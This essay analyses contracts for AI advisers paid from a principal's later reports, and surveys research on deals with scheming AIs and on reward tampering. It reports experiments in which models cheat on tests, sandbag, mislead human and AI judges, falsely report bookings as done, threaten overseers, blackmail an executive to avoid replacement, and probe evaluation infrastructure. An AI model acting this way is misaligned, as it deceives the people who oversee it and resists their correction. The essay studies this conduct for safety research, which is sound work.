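A principal with a few scruples may get worse advice than one with none. Say lying bothers her as much as losing 6 would, and she would owe the adviser 10 under plan A, which is better for her, and 5 under plan B. She would report honestly under B but not under A, so the adviser expects 5 from B and nothing from A, and always recommends B. If she had no scruples, the adviser would expect nothing from either plan and might pick A by chance. Cutting the adviser's share to 5% would solve this, because she would never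 owe more than 5 and so would always report honestly.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's principal can't cheat in this way, because she commits to a rule and the outcome then determines the payment. If she reports her utility later instead, the report rests on her judgement, which no court can check. Economists call this *subjective evaluation* and have studied it mostly in employers who promise bonuses for good work.

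### Reports that only train a system

If engineers use the report only as a training signal, the principal saves nothing by under-reporting her utility. She may still want to misreport it, because her reports shape what the system learns to recommend.

Suppose the system estimates that plan A succeeds 60% of the time, but the principal believes it succeeds only 40% of the time, which would make A worth less to her than B. She can steer the system towards B by deliberately reporting each success of plan A as 70, which is the figure that made the adviser choose B when she undervalued A by mistake. If she is right, she gains 10 per project until the system would have corrected its estimate anyway. If the system is right, she loses 10 per project for as long as she keeps misreporting.

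She might also exaggerate how bad failures are so that the system is more careful. If she reports −100 whenever plan A fails, her reports for A average 20 and the system avoids it, even though it is good for her. If the system models her well, it may learn to discount the exaggeration, which tempts her to exaggerate more, and her reports gradually stop being informative. Distorting her reports helps only when she knows something the system doesn't, so a person supervising a better-informed system usually does best to report what she thinks.

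### Repeated dealings

When the reward is a real payment, the threat of losing the adviser can keep the principal honest. Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, studies agreements that no court enforces and that hold only because both sides want to keep working together. He finds that this limits how much the principal can promise.

To see why, suppose the choice between plans A and B comes up every month and both sides can see how a plan turned out. With the adviser's help, the principal gets 60 on average and pays 6, which leaves 54. Without it, she would choose plan B and get 50, so the relationship is worth 4 a month to her. If she cheats after a success, she saves 10 and the adviser never works for her again. Let δ be the probability, each month, that there will be another month. The future she gives up is then worth

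4 × δ / (1 − δ),

which exceeds 10 only if δ is above 5/7, or about 71%. With a 1% share, she would save only 1 by cheating and lose 9.4 a month, so a δ of 10% would be enough.

Her honesty also depends on how well she could do after breaking her word. Suppose she has an imperfect formula for rating results that would still get her 53 a month, after payment, if the adviser no longer trusted her. The relationship is then worth only 1 a month, and δ must be above 91% for her to report honestly. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* shows more generally that when objective measures are close enough to perfect, no informal promise is feasible, because the firm does too well after reneging. A principal who defines most of her utility in advance may therefore find it harder to convince an adviser that she will report the rest honestly, although objective and subjective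 measures can also reinforce each other.

If the adviser can't see the outcome, it can't tell a false report of failure from a true one, so it has to risk ending the relationship after every report of failure. Suppose the relationship is worth 25 to the principal, and the adviser leaves with probability 0.4 whenever she reports that plan A failed. She then loses 10 on average by reporting failure, exactly what the report saves her. But plan A fails 40% of the time, so even if she never lies, there is a 16% chance that they part after each project.

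The threat also requires an adviser that remembers how the principal treated it and can leave. A company that can erase an AI system's memory, or start a fresh copy, has much less to lose by reporting dishonestly.

### Paying the same whatever the report

*Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (MacLeod, 2003) uses bonuses instead of the threat of dismissal. The principal commits to spending the same amount whatever she reports, and any part the agent doesn't earn goes to a third party or to nobody.

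In the example, the principal sets aside 10 for every project. She pays the adviser 10% of the utility she reports and gives away the rest of the 10. The adviser gets all 10 if plan A succeeds and nothing if it fails, while plan B brings it 5. Because the principal spends 10 whatever she reports, she saves nothing by lying. The adviser can therefore count on an average of 6 from plan A, more than the 5 from plan B, and recommend plan A.

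As a result, she loses an extra 4 on average. She now keeps 60 − 10 = 50 from plan A, which is no better than choosing plan B with no adviser. But the waste shrinks with the share. With a 1% share, she sets aside 1 and keeps 59.

If an unearned bonus goes to a third party, the principal pays the same whatever she reports, so she has no reason to lie but also no reason to be honest. A small favour may be enough to bribe her, as when her report is only a training signal. After a failure, she and the AI would both rather split the bonus of 10 than see it go to a stranger, so someone else has to hold the money and enforce the rule. The choice of recipient also matters, because if she values money given to a particular charity at 30% of its face value, falsely reporting a failure is worth 3 to her. Real contracts that send unearned bonuses to third parties are hard to find.

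The principal can waste less if the adviser also reports how the plan went. *Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers* (2022) describes contracts of this kind, which specify what the worker receives and what the firm spends for each pair of reports. For example, the principal could spend 10 if either she or the adviser reports success, with the adviser receiving the 10 only if she reports success. If she alone reports failure, the 10 goes to the third party. If both report failure, she spends nothing. If the adviser always saw and reported the true outcome, her average cost for plan A would fall back to 6.

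The AI's view is rarely that reliable. If it mistakes one success in four for a failure, the average penalty to the principal for lying about a success is only 7.5, and the penalty for disagreement has to rise to about 13.3 to keep her honest. In *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation Revisited*, Chen, Chen and Ho (2016) find that when the two sides' information is correlated, the agent's pay should depend only on what the principal observed if he dislikes risk and her information is relatively more precise.

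The adviser's report gives it a new way to pressure the principal. After a real failure, it can threaten to claim success, which would cost her 10, unless she reports success as well. MacLeod and Tan (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, study contracts in which the agent's own information affects its pay. They conclude that, for experts such as physicians and financial advisers, such contracts are much harder to design than contracts that leave the evaluation to the principal.

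These remedies come from models of effort, so applying them to advice raises a further problem. MacLeod finds that subjective evaluation compresses pay, and Levin's best contracts have only two levels of pay when effort is hidden. Two levels may be enough to make someone work hard, but they can lead an adviser to recommend the wrong plan, as happened when the principal paid only for results of at least 100. To get the right recommendation, the principal has to keep pay proportional to utility and accept whatever waste that brings.

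### Paying AI systems for cooperation

Since 2025, researchers have proposed paying AI systems for help that people may be able to judge only much later. They mainly have in mind *schemers*, AI systems that hide aims of their own while appearing to cooperate. In *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, a company offers such a system a donation to a foundation that will further its interests. In return, the system might show how it has been deceiving its developers, stop sabotaging safety research, or point out security flaws. Someone holds most of the money in escrow until people can check whether the system kept its side of the deal.

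The AI company would do the checking after the world has adjusted to advanced AI. Redwood expects the company to have trustworthy AI systems by then that are more powerful than the one being judged, and tools for reading that system's motives directly. The company could search old records for sabotage or for useful ideas that the system held back. The deal could also leave its exact terms to a future superintelligent mediator and "a future truth commission". Either way, the company gets the system's help now and learns years later what it owes, like the principal who already has her 100.

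Better tools make honest mistakes rarer, but they don't stop a company that knows the answer from lying to avoid paying. The escrow can help with that only if the company never gets the unearned part back. If that money goes elsewhere when the system fails the test, the company gains nothing by reporting a failure, as in MacLeod's contract.

*Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* considers paying each AI f × V, where V is the value it produced for humans and f is a fixed fraction. This resembles the share rule, except that V has to be measured against a baseline. Suppose the company ends up with a utility of 60, but would have had 50 without the system and 0 if the system had sabotaged it. If f is 10%, the payment is 1 with a baseline of 50 and 6 with a baseline of 0. A company that picks the baseline afterwards can underpay without misstating any facts, while a baseline of 0 pays the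 system for merely refraining from harm.

An alternative in the *Notes* is to reward each system enough that it doesn't regret having helped. That would give more to a ruthless system that wants paperclips than to one with scruples about hurting people, since the scrupulous one would have helped for less. It might even encourage systems to make their own preferences more aggressive.

### Why an AI should believe the promise

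An employee who doubts his employer can ask former colleagues or hire a lawyer, but an AI system sees only what its developers show it, and they already test it on invented situations. They can also get its information, erase its memory of the conversation and never pay. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, the system's lack of legal personhood makes it unusually easy to break a promise to it after it has helped. Redwood's foundation would have trustees who sign contracts on the system's behalf, so the system would rely more on the trustees than on the company.

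Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* adds three policies. First, the company would never deceive its systems about deals. Second, it would choose a string of text, block outside users from entering it, and always tell the truth when the string is present. Third, it would compensate any system that helped people against its own interests, especially if the system did so because someone had misled it. The company would save the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that later investigators could rerun the system and work out what it was owed.

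Public promises would help because people would discuss them online, and later models would be trained on the discussion. Those models might recognise that it was too large and natural for the company to have faked. This works somewhat like Levin's repeated dealings, except that the system the company cheats can't retaliate, and the penalty comes from its successors, which were trained on discussion of the case.

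AIs that read about past deals with models would find a mixed record. Ryan Greenblatt offered a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a deal for revealing that it objected to its training. The experimenters kept their main commitments, though the original prompt contained false statements about the setting. In an earlier experiment, researchers made a similar offer to models trained to hide a harmful goal and didn't follow through even when the model confessed.

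Smaller promises are easier to believe. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training systems to value extra money less and less, with a utility such as

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

for a wealth of w dollars. Suppose such a system thinks that a rebellion would succeed with probability 50%, and that people would pay it x dollars for cooperating with probability 51%. Even unlimited wealth gives it a utility of just 1, so it cooperates if 0.51 × u(x) is more than 0.5, which takes about $394. Spread over time, at a discount rate of 10% a year, that comes to roughly 10 cents a day. A company saves almost nothing by withholding such a sum, and by paying it regularly it can build up a long record of keeping its word.

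However, if the system thought the chance of payment was too low, say 49%, it would refuse any offer, no matter how large. This kind of utility also interferes with the share rule at higher stakes. When plan A pays the adviser $10 or nothing and plan B pays $5, the utility curve is nearly straight, so the adviser still recommends A. When plan A pays $1,000 or nothing and plan B pays $500, the adviser values A at about 0.60 and B at 0.99, so it recommends B.

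A system that values resources in proportion to their amount would accept a less certain payment if it were larger, but the sums become enormous. The *Notes* consider an offer of half of all future resources. If there is a 50% chance that people will honour the offer, and the system halves that probability because it distrusts the evidence, the offer is worth an eighth of all future resources to it. That might dissuade it from a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success, but not from one with a 20% chance.

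### Objections and replies

One commenter on the *Notes* objected that an AI company can't come close to guaranteeing how anyone will treat its old models decades from now, and that such promises might damage the credibility of human promises in general. A commenter on the *Taxonomy* doubted that technology companies have any authority to bargain for their government or for humanity. The author agreed, and would welcome governments as the human party if they took the risk seriously. Redwood's answer to overpromising is to cap payments and be open about the cap, since no company could hand over most of the future.

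Another objection is that a system can never rule out that the whole deal is a test. The *Taxonomy* replies that the system should act as if the world is broadly what it seems, because if everything it sees is false, its choice makes little difference. It can then ask whether faking this offer would take more resources than honouring it, which a system that does AI research might judge quite well. However, the *Taxonomy* also concedes that current systems have no source of information that is safe from human tampering, and that researchers can plant plausible false beliefs in a model by training it on tens of thousands of documents. The reply therefore depends on reliable information that developers have yet to give current systems.

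It is also unclear whether a model wants payment, or which entity would be making the deal. Transformer's article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that some researchers don't think a model has to want payment, as long as the offer changes its behaviour. That may be enough for the theory of incentives, but it makes the result harder to judge. Redwood suggests paying only systems that really were scheming and really could help, because a model might accept a deal for no particular reason. A company could use the same condition to avoid paying what it owes, by deciding that a confession wasn't genuine. The *Notes* recommend stating in the offer that payment depends on further tests of whether the model's answers are consistent.

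The *Taxonomy* would avoid much of this by favouring payments that the system can verify at once and that nobody can take back, such as computing time it uses immediately. The company then has no chance to under-report later. But it has to decide what the help is worth before it pays, which is easiest when it can check the help on the spot, as with a demonstration of a security flaw. If the system promises not to sabotage next year's research, the company must either pay before it knows whether the system kept its word or ask the system to trust a later judgement.

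## What trained systems do to graders and human evaluators

An adviser has reason to offer bribes, make threats or give slanted accounts only if it acts to obtain its reward. Developers train AI systems on rewards, but researchers disagree about whether the trained systems try to obtain reward.

### Whether a trained system pursues its reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with how its reward is provided. The argument starts with what an agent can learn about its goal. Suppose the principal types her utility into a form after each project, and a program gives the adviser a reward equal to a tenth of that number. The adviser might suppose that it earns reward by making projects go well for her, or by getting high numbers into the form. As long as she has always typed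 the true figure, its experience fits both ideas equally well.

The adviser could test whether its reward depends on how projects go or on the number in the form by getting a false number into the form. If the program based the reward on the false number, that would rule out the first hypothesis. No test could rule out the second, because the program reads only the form. An agent that plans ahead therefore has a reason to run the test and, after seeing the result, to take over the form. Cohen and colleagues call this intervening in the provision of reward. The reward then no longer represents what people meant it to represent.

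In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen counts six assumptions behind the argument. Roughly, the agent plans over a long period in an environment it doesn't fully understand, and it forms hypotheses about that environment, including where its rewards come from, at least as well as people do. It sensibly weighs what it could gain and lose from an experiment, and it would lose little by testing where its rewards come from. Nothing in its design strongly favours the hypothesis that people intended. Some way of seizing the reward exists, and the agent can beat the people who try to stop it. Cohen concludes that such an agent would cause everyone to die, but the share rule has a problem even if the agent only takes over the form.

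Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people shouldn't expect a trained system to pursue reward. In his account, reward changes a system during training. When a robot drops a piece of litter in the bin and receives a reward, the training algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to it. Those were mostly about litter and bins, so the robot gets better at seeking out litter. It may later learn that a button in the next room delivers its rewards, but training hasn't strengthened any tendency to press it. A robot that wanted a clean floor would avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of picking up litter.

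Training selects systems that score highly, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies a high score, such as a clean floor when the task is cleaning. Turner points to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants without making that their chief aim.

Critics reply that a high score doesn't always mean a clean floor. If the person who presses the reward button sometimes rewards a robot that has swept the litter under a rug, a system that does whatever it expects her to reward will outscore one that cleans properly, and training should favour it. The two would score equally only if the reward matched the task perfectly.

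Turner has since given up part of his argument. He had reasoned that a system's aims would form early in training, before it knew anything about rewards. But language models have read a great deal about rewards and graders by the time reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he once did, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that mainly pursues the reward signal. Cohen's argument doesn't require a system to value reward for its own sake. A video game player may chase points because she is competitive, but an onlooker can predict much of her play without knowing that.

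High scores can't settle whether trained systems seek reward itself, because both sides of the dispute expect them. Cases of language models hard-coding the answers to tests can't settle it either, since a system may have learned the trick as a habit. When a model writes that some action will earn more reward, it may be using the word loosely or repeating what it has read about AI. A better test makes a system choose between finishing a task and getting more reward. Turner would count his prediction as wrong if ordinary training produced a system that chose more reward and an unfinished task over a finished task with no extra reward, more than 70% of the time and across many kinds of task. The system would also have to act on the reward itself, for example by altering stored scores or deceiving whoever assigns them.

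Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a system could have any of several aims close to reward-seeking, some of them at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself. The exact aim matters less to the principal than whether the adviser's behavior depends on what it expects her to report.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, tested this directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning and trained two copies of each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described an automated grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The team used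 documents because a capable model may recognise a statement of the grader's preference in the prompt as a test and act accordingly, although prompting would have been easier.

Each copy then promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and received a programming task that it could finish only with that tool. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 24% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. For a version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, in about 300 runs of each kind. The difference between the two rates grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

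Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions of the model also sided with the grader more than earlier ones did on matters of style, such as which of two ways to write a loop in Python. The effect changed comparatively little over training when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so reinforcement learning hadn't simply made the model more responsive to everyone's wishes. In one transcript the team chose as an example, the model answers 4 when a user asks for a random odd number but a stray note shows that the grader rewards even ones.

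*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, describes tests of the method. The team trained three copies of an open model, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each copy had been trained to please. The team also applied it to two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. In one, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The other, which had taken up cheating less thoroughly, changed far less.

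This is good evidence that ordinary training can make a model's conduct depend heavily on what it thinks its grader wants. It doesn't meet Turner's standard, because the models never touched the reward itself. They chose the conduct that they believed would score well, and the test can't tell whether a model values approval or uses it to protect something else. The versions of o3 had also had no safety training, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. (Both sets of documents made the early version more honest than it had been before, perhaps because they talked so much about honesty, so the gap between the copies is more informative than either rate.)

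Under the share rule, a model like the late version would recommend whatever it expected the principal to mark highly. Whether it would also try to raise her marks is a separate question. An experiment may find that a system can mislead its evaluator, that it tends to do so when someone gives it a goal, or that rewards taught it to do so. Hudson's claim that later reports encourage manipulation needs the third kind of evidence.

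### Fixed graders

A grader with a fixed standard, such as a set of tests or an answer key, is the closest current practice comes to defining utility in advance. An agent can't improve its score on such a standard through flattery, but it may be able to pass the tests or match the answers without doing the work.

*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents take opportunities to cheat. Its assignments cover ten categories, from mathematical research to board games, and most of them contain a planted clue to something that would spare the agent the work. In one assignment, the agent competes to work out where someone took a photograph, and the image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. The agent is allowed to notice the clue, but trying to read the file counts as cheating.

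The average cheating rates for nine agents ranged from 11.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. An agent's average is a poor predictor of its rate on any one kind of work. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in none of the creative writing episodes but in 62% of the mathematics episodes, where the temptation was a planted proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cheated in every episode of tedious calculation and in none of the software engineering tasks. During a protein design task, an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next step.

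How much of this is knowing misconduct is debatable, because many assignments don't explicitly forbid the shortcut. They rely on common sense, like an interviewer who expects a candidate to work alone. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a similar reminder could lower the rates substantially, though Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after a reminder to do its own work. Small changes to the setting also had large effects. Rewording one sentence of a chess task cut cheating sharply, while the cheating rate of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 41.6% to 96.6% when the researchers swapped the software that connects it to its tools. But misunderstanding can't explain everything, since agents cheated no less often in episodes where they said they suspected their honesty was being tested.

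On 69 matched assignments, two older models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than three newer models. They found fewer of the planted clues and were less likely to act on the ones they found. The comparison covers only four kinds of task, and GPT-5 still cheated in 95% of the photograph episodes.

Agents also cheat when nobody has set out bait. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute) covers tests in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. Each test has rules about what the model may attack. An automated monitor went through the records for actions that broke the rules or fell outside the task, and found attempts by every model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

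| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The true rates may be higher, since the monitor can miss cases. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often.

Some models went beyond looking up answers and attacked systems outside the test, or probed the evaluation software to see whether it would reveal the solution. On a task that a configuration error had made impossible, one model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This is close to what Cohen and colleagues predict, since the model targeted the infrastructure running the test, but a single case on a broken task is weak evidence of a general aim.

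When AISI asked models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, perhaps in some cases because they had misunderstood the rules. A principal who relied on such a model's account of a project might never learn of the cheating. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, has also found that agents can use their tools to cheat.

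These studies measure what finished models tend to do when someone gives them a task and a target. They can't show which part of training produced the tendency. AISI thinks the tendency depends substantially on each developer's training techniques, including the training meant to make models behave well.

### AI judges

When no test can check a result, developers increasingly ask another AI model to judge it. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested whether an agent's description of its own work could mislead such a judge. The researchers rewrote the agents' written reasoning in 800 records of tasks on websites, but left every action and screenshot unchanged. In one record, an agent looking for a hotel picked March 31 as the arrival date instead of March 30. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as judge, spotted the mistake in the original record, but passed the work after the researchers changed the reasoning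 to claim that the site had confirmed March 30.

Invented progress of this kind was the most effective method tested. For two of the nine judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, it added 20 to 30 percentage points to the share of failures they marked as successes. Rewriting the reasoning in a more confident tone, without new claims, added 5 to 10 points. Judges that were better at interpreting screenshots were less affected, and warning the judges helped but did not solve the problem. All nine judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

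The researchers wrote the misleading text themselves, so these results are about the weakness of the judges. In a smaller trial, agents wrote the text. The researchers told one agent to report its difficulties frankly and another to sound confident and play them down. The two succeeded about equally often on 50 web tasks, but the judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 points. An adviser whose reporter is an AI judge could therefore gain a good deal by changing its tone. The trial does not show that an agent would learn to do this on its own.

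### What systems learn from people's approval

To find out whether a system learns manipulation from reports, researchers have to reward it with evaluations and watch how its behaviour changes, as they did in two 2024 studies.

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained language models on rewards that stood in for human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers. Training made the models no better at the tasks, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by about 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and about 18 for programming problems. Without being asked to mislead anyone, the models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that were harder to read.

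Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, where attempts to book travel sometimes failed, the model learned to tell users that the failed bookings had gone through, because users rated the conversation before they could find out. In another experiment, where only about 2% of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, so a check on its average behaviour could easily have missed the problem.

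Researchers have therefore observed systems learning to deceive and manipulate when trained on evaluations of their work. But AI models played the users in Williams's experiments, and real people may be harder or easier to fool. Wen's evaluators were real people, but the rewards didn't come from their verdicts. Neither study shows a system learning to change what people value in order to get better marks. The results fit both sides of the dispute about reward, because training can strengthen a misleading style whether or not a system thinks about its marks.

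Flattery is a milder case. Phan and colleagues explain that people often prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their preferences can make a model favour agreement over truth. One category of CheatBench measures this by having a model estimate the probability of an event, with and without being told what the user believes or has invested in. The nine models moved their estimates 9% to 35% of the available distance towards the user's side. An adviser that did this while discussing a finished project would reinforce the principal's existing opinion of it.

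Since 2024, comparable behaviour has appeared in the training of much larger models. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run after its agents learned to address reviewers their instructions never mentioned. The agents had also learned to add many disclaimers to satisfy a reward for honesty. Højmark and colleagues cite another case from Anthropic's documentation, in which Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without permission and submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. The agents that addressed their reviewers are the nearest parallel so far to an adviser learning to influence its reporter, but the account is brief and doesn't establish that their messages swayed anyone.

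If a grader rewards cheating, a model may cheat in other situations too. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes a 2025 Anthropic result in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning later misbehaved in unrelated tests. In 2024, Anthropic had looked for a similar progression by training models on simpler forms of gaming, including flattery. These models sometimes altered the code that calculated their own reward, but in well under 1% of trials. Turner takes this rarity as support for his view.

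A newer Anthropic experiment, which Phan and colleagues also cite, makes that result less reassuring. Researchers trained agents on deliberately exploitable tasks, and in simulation the agents attacked outside systems to get higher rewards. Turner could fairly answer that the researchers set out to create such an agent, whereas his prediction concerns ordinary training.

### Persuasion and deception on request

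How much an adviser could gain from influencing its principal depends partly on how persuasive it is. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI systems more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A principal reporting on a plan may be harder to persuade than a potential donor, because she has seen some of the results herself. Having seen them helps her less when they are hard to interpret and the adviser explains them to her.

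*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested influence on AI overseers, whose position is closer to a reporter's. One agent submitted something that the overseer had grounds to refuse, such as a program with a security flaw, a proposal that conflicted with a data protection policy or a research report that departed from its registered method. The researchers told this agent to win approval by persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared its results with those of an agent without these instructions. They ran 100 trials for each combination of models and scenario.

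Instructions to deceive raised approval by 31 percentage points on average, instructions to persuade by 19, and instructions to coerce by 6. Agents with these instructions could try again after a refusal, while the comparison runs stopped at the overseer's first decision, so the extra attempts account for part of each increase. The researchers had forbidden the persuaders to make things up, but 57% of the persuasion runs contained a false claim.

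In the code reviews, deceivers often won approval without telling a provable lie, by making claims about how the program would run in practice. They had no way of knowing whether these claims were true, and the documents neither confirmed nor contradicted them. The overseers then repeated the claims as fact. An adviser could make the same kind of claim when it describes how a plan turned out.

In another setting, two agents worked side by side on AI safety research, and one had hidden instructions to steer the other in an unproductive direction. The share of runs in which the other agent changed direction rose by 21 percentage points. As with the overseers, the agents were following instructions, so the figure measures what they can do, not how often they would try without instructions.

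### Threats and bribes

To test coercion, Smith and colleagues gave the agent tools that could disrupt the overseer's work or expose a named person to harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run with an overseer, while Anthropic's Claude models almost never did. The threats seem to have achieved little. Kimi K2.6 threatened in 98% of its runs and won approval in 18%, no more often than Claude Opus 4.6, which made hardly any threats. When overseers refused after a threat, they pointed out the coercion 80% of the time and usually added that it had not affected their assessment.

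These overseers acted as though the threatened harm would not affect them, but a person whose files or reputation were at stake might act differently. The experiment also leaves out Christiano's implicit extortion, which would require the overseer to learn from experience over many runs.

The best-known evidence of AI systems threatening people comes from tests that Anthropic published in 2025. In one scenario, a model that manages a company's email learns that an executive is about to replace it and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Nobody had told them to, so the tests are better evidence of a tendency to threaten people than Smith and colleagues' experiment is. But Anthropic invented the people, placed the compromising emails where the model would find them, and left it few other ways to avoid being replaced.

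The models in those tests were trying to avoid replacement, and the tests did not offer them a better evaluation. No published experiment appears to show a system learning to threaten evaluators because earlier threats had led to better reports.

There is even less evidence on bribery. Smith and colleagues gave their agents no way to offer the overseer anything, and nobody seems to have trained a system on reports from an evaluator it could bribe. This may be because ordinary evaluators rate an answer and move on, so the system has nothing to offer them and no later chance to keep a promise. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen only behavior that a system has tried, and a system is more likely to try a flattering phrase by chance than a complete bargain. A proper test would need a reporter with other work that the system could help with, and enough repeated dealings for each to learn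 that the other kept its word.

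## Definitions and reports the agent cannot influence

The principal can fix in advance a procedure that will determine the utility later, and make sure that nothing the adviser does can change the result. This is a middle course between defining the utility outright and accepting whatever she later reports. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with an envelope. If someone tells an agent to maximise the reward function that she sealed in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can't affect the contents. If she tells it to maximise whatever function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the function itself. But she could tell it to maximise the function she would have put there if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still write on the paper, but what it wrote would be no evidence of what she would otherwise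 have written.

### Where an agent can tamper

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study such arrangements with causal influence diagrams, in which an arrow runs from one variable to another that it may affect. For the share rule, the main line of the diagram would be

recommendation → true outcome → recorded outcome → report → reward.

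The principal wants the adviser to raise its reward only by improving the true outcome. But the diagram may also have arrows from the adviser's actions straight to the record, to the report, or to the program that turns the report into a reward. If no path of arrows leads from an action through some variable to the reward, the adviser can't gain reward by changing that variable. An arrow means only that an effect is possible, so a diagram can rule out an incentive to tamper but can't prove that one exists.

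An adviser could tamper with the reward function by rewriting the program so that it pays 100% of the reported utility instead of 10%. If people train or update the reward function from reports, the adviser could tamper with that feedback by bribing, threatening or flattering the people who report. It could instead falsify the measured outcome. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that uses a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have reached its destination, and stops driving. Plan C, which puts the adviser in charge of the figures the reporter sees, mostly involves this last kind of tampering, because the reporter may value those figures honestly.

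To stop an agent tampering with its reward function, designers can have it judge possible futures by the function it has now. Such an adviser would see no benefit in changing 10% to 100%, because the present formula gives no extra credit for the change. The agent might still want to protect its present function from correction. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a robot to move diamonds to a goal area, but the robot is mistakenly rewarded for moving rocks there. The user corrects the mistake if the robot passes him. If the robot considers how the correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids him and gathers rocks. If it plans as though its present function will guide everything it does, it has no reason to avoid him and ends up gathering diamonds. In a similar experiment that Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, an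 ordinary agent tampered and collected more reward, while an agent that used its current function was much better at bringing diamonds.

This remedy also removes the motive for tampering with feedback, since the agent's choices don't depend on what its function will be tomorrow. However, the agent needs a function to start with, and a principal who plans to report her utility later hasn't supplied one. The agent could instead treat her reports as evidence about a fixed utility function that it can't observe. A bribed report is poor evidence, so the adviser gains nothing by obtaining it. But the designers have to tell the agent how reports relate to true utility, because nobody can observe true utility to check. If their model leaves out bribery, the agent will read a bribed report as an honest one.

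To deal with false measurements, people can instead base the reward on what the agent believes about the outcome. An adviser that has slanted the figures for plan C still believes the plan is worth 20, so it would earn 2. This works only if people can read the agent's beliefs accurately and the agent has had some evidence of the true outcome. Everitt and colleagues also consider reward functions that depend on the whole history of what the agent did and observed. If a reliable way of doing the task exists, these functions can in principle always solve the problem by rewarding only that course of action, but programming it directly would usually be easier.

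The remedies are compatible, so a principal who faces more than one kind of tampering can combine them.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues define what it means for an agent to have no influence over the reward function it learns. Their agent takes actions and makes observations, which together form a history h. A learning process then gives each possible reward function R a probability P(R | h), and weighting the functions by these probabilities gives an expected reward function, e(h). The process is *unriggable* if the average

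Σ P(h | π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π, and stays independent of the agent's later choices at every point along the way. In other words, the agent can't push its expected reward function in any direction.

The process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on the environment, μ, and the history matters only as evidence about μ:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

Their example is a child choosing between banking and medicine, who will ask one parent and adopt the answer as a goal. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The process is unriggable because each goal has a 50% chance whichever parent the child asks. It is still influenceable, because the parents may disagree. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the goal depends on which parent the child asks, so no fact about the world settles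 it.

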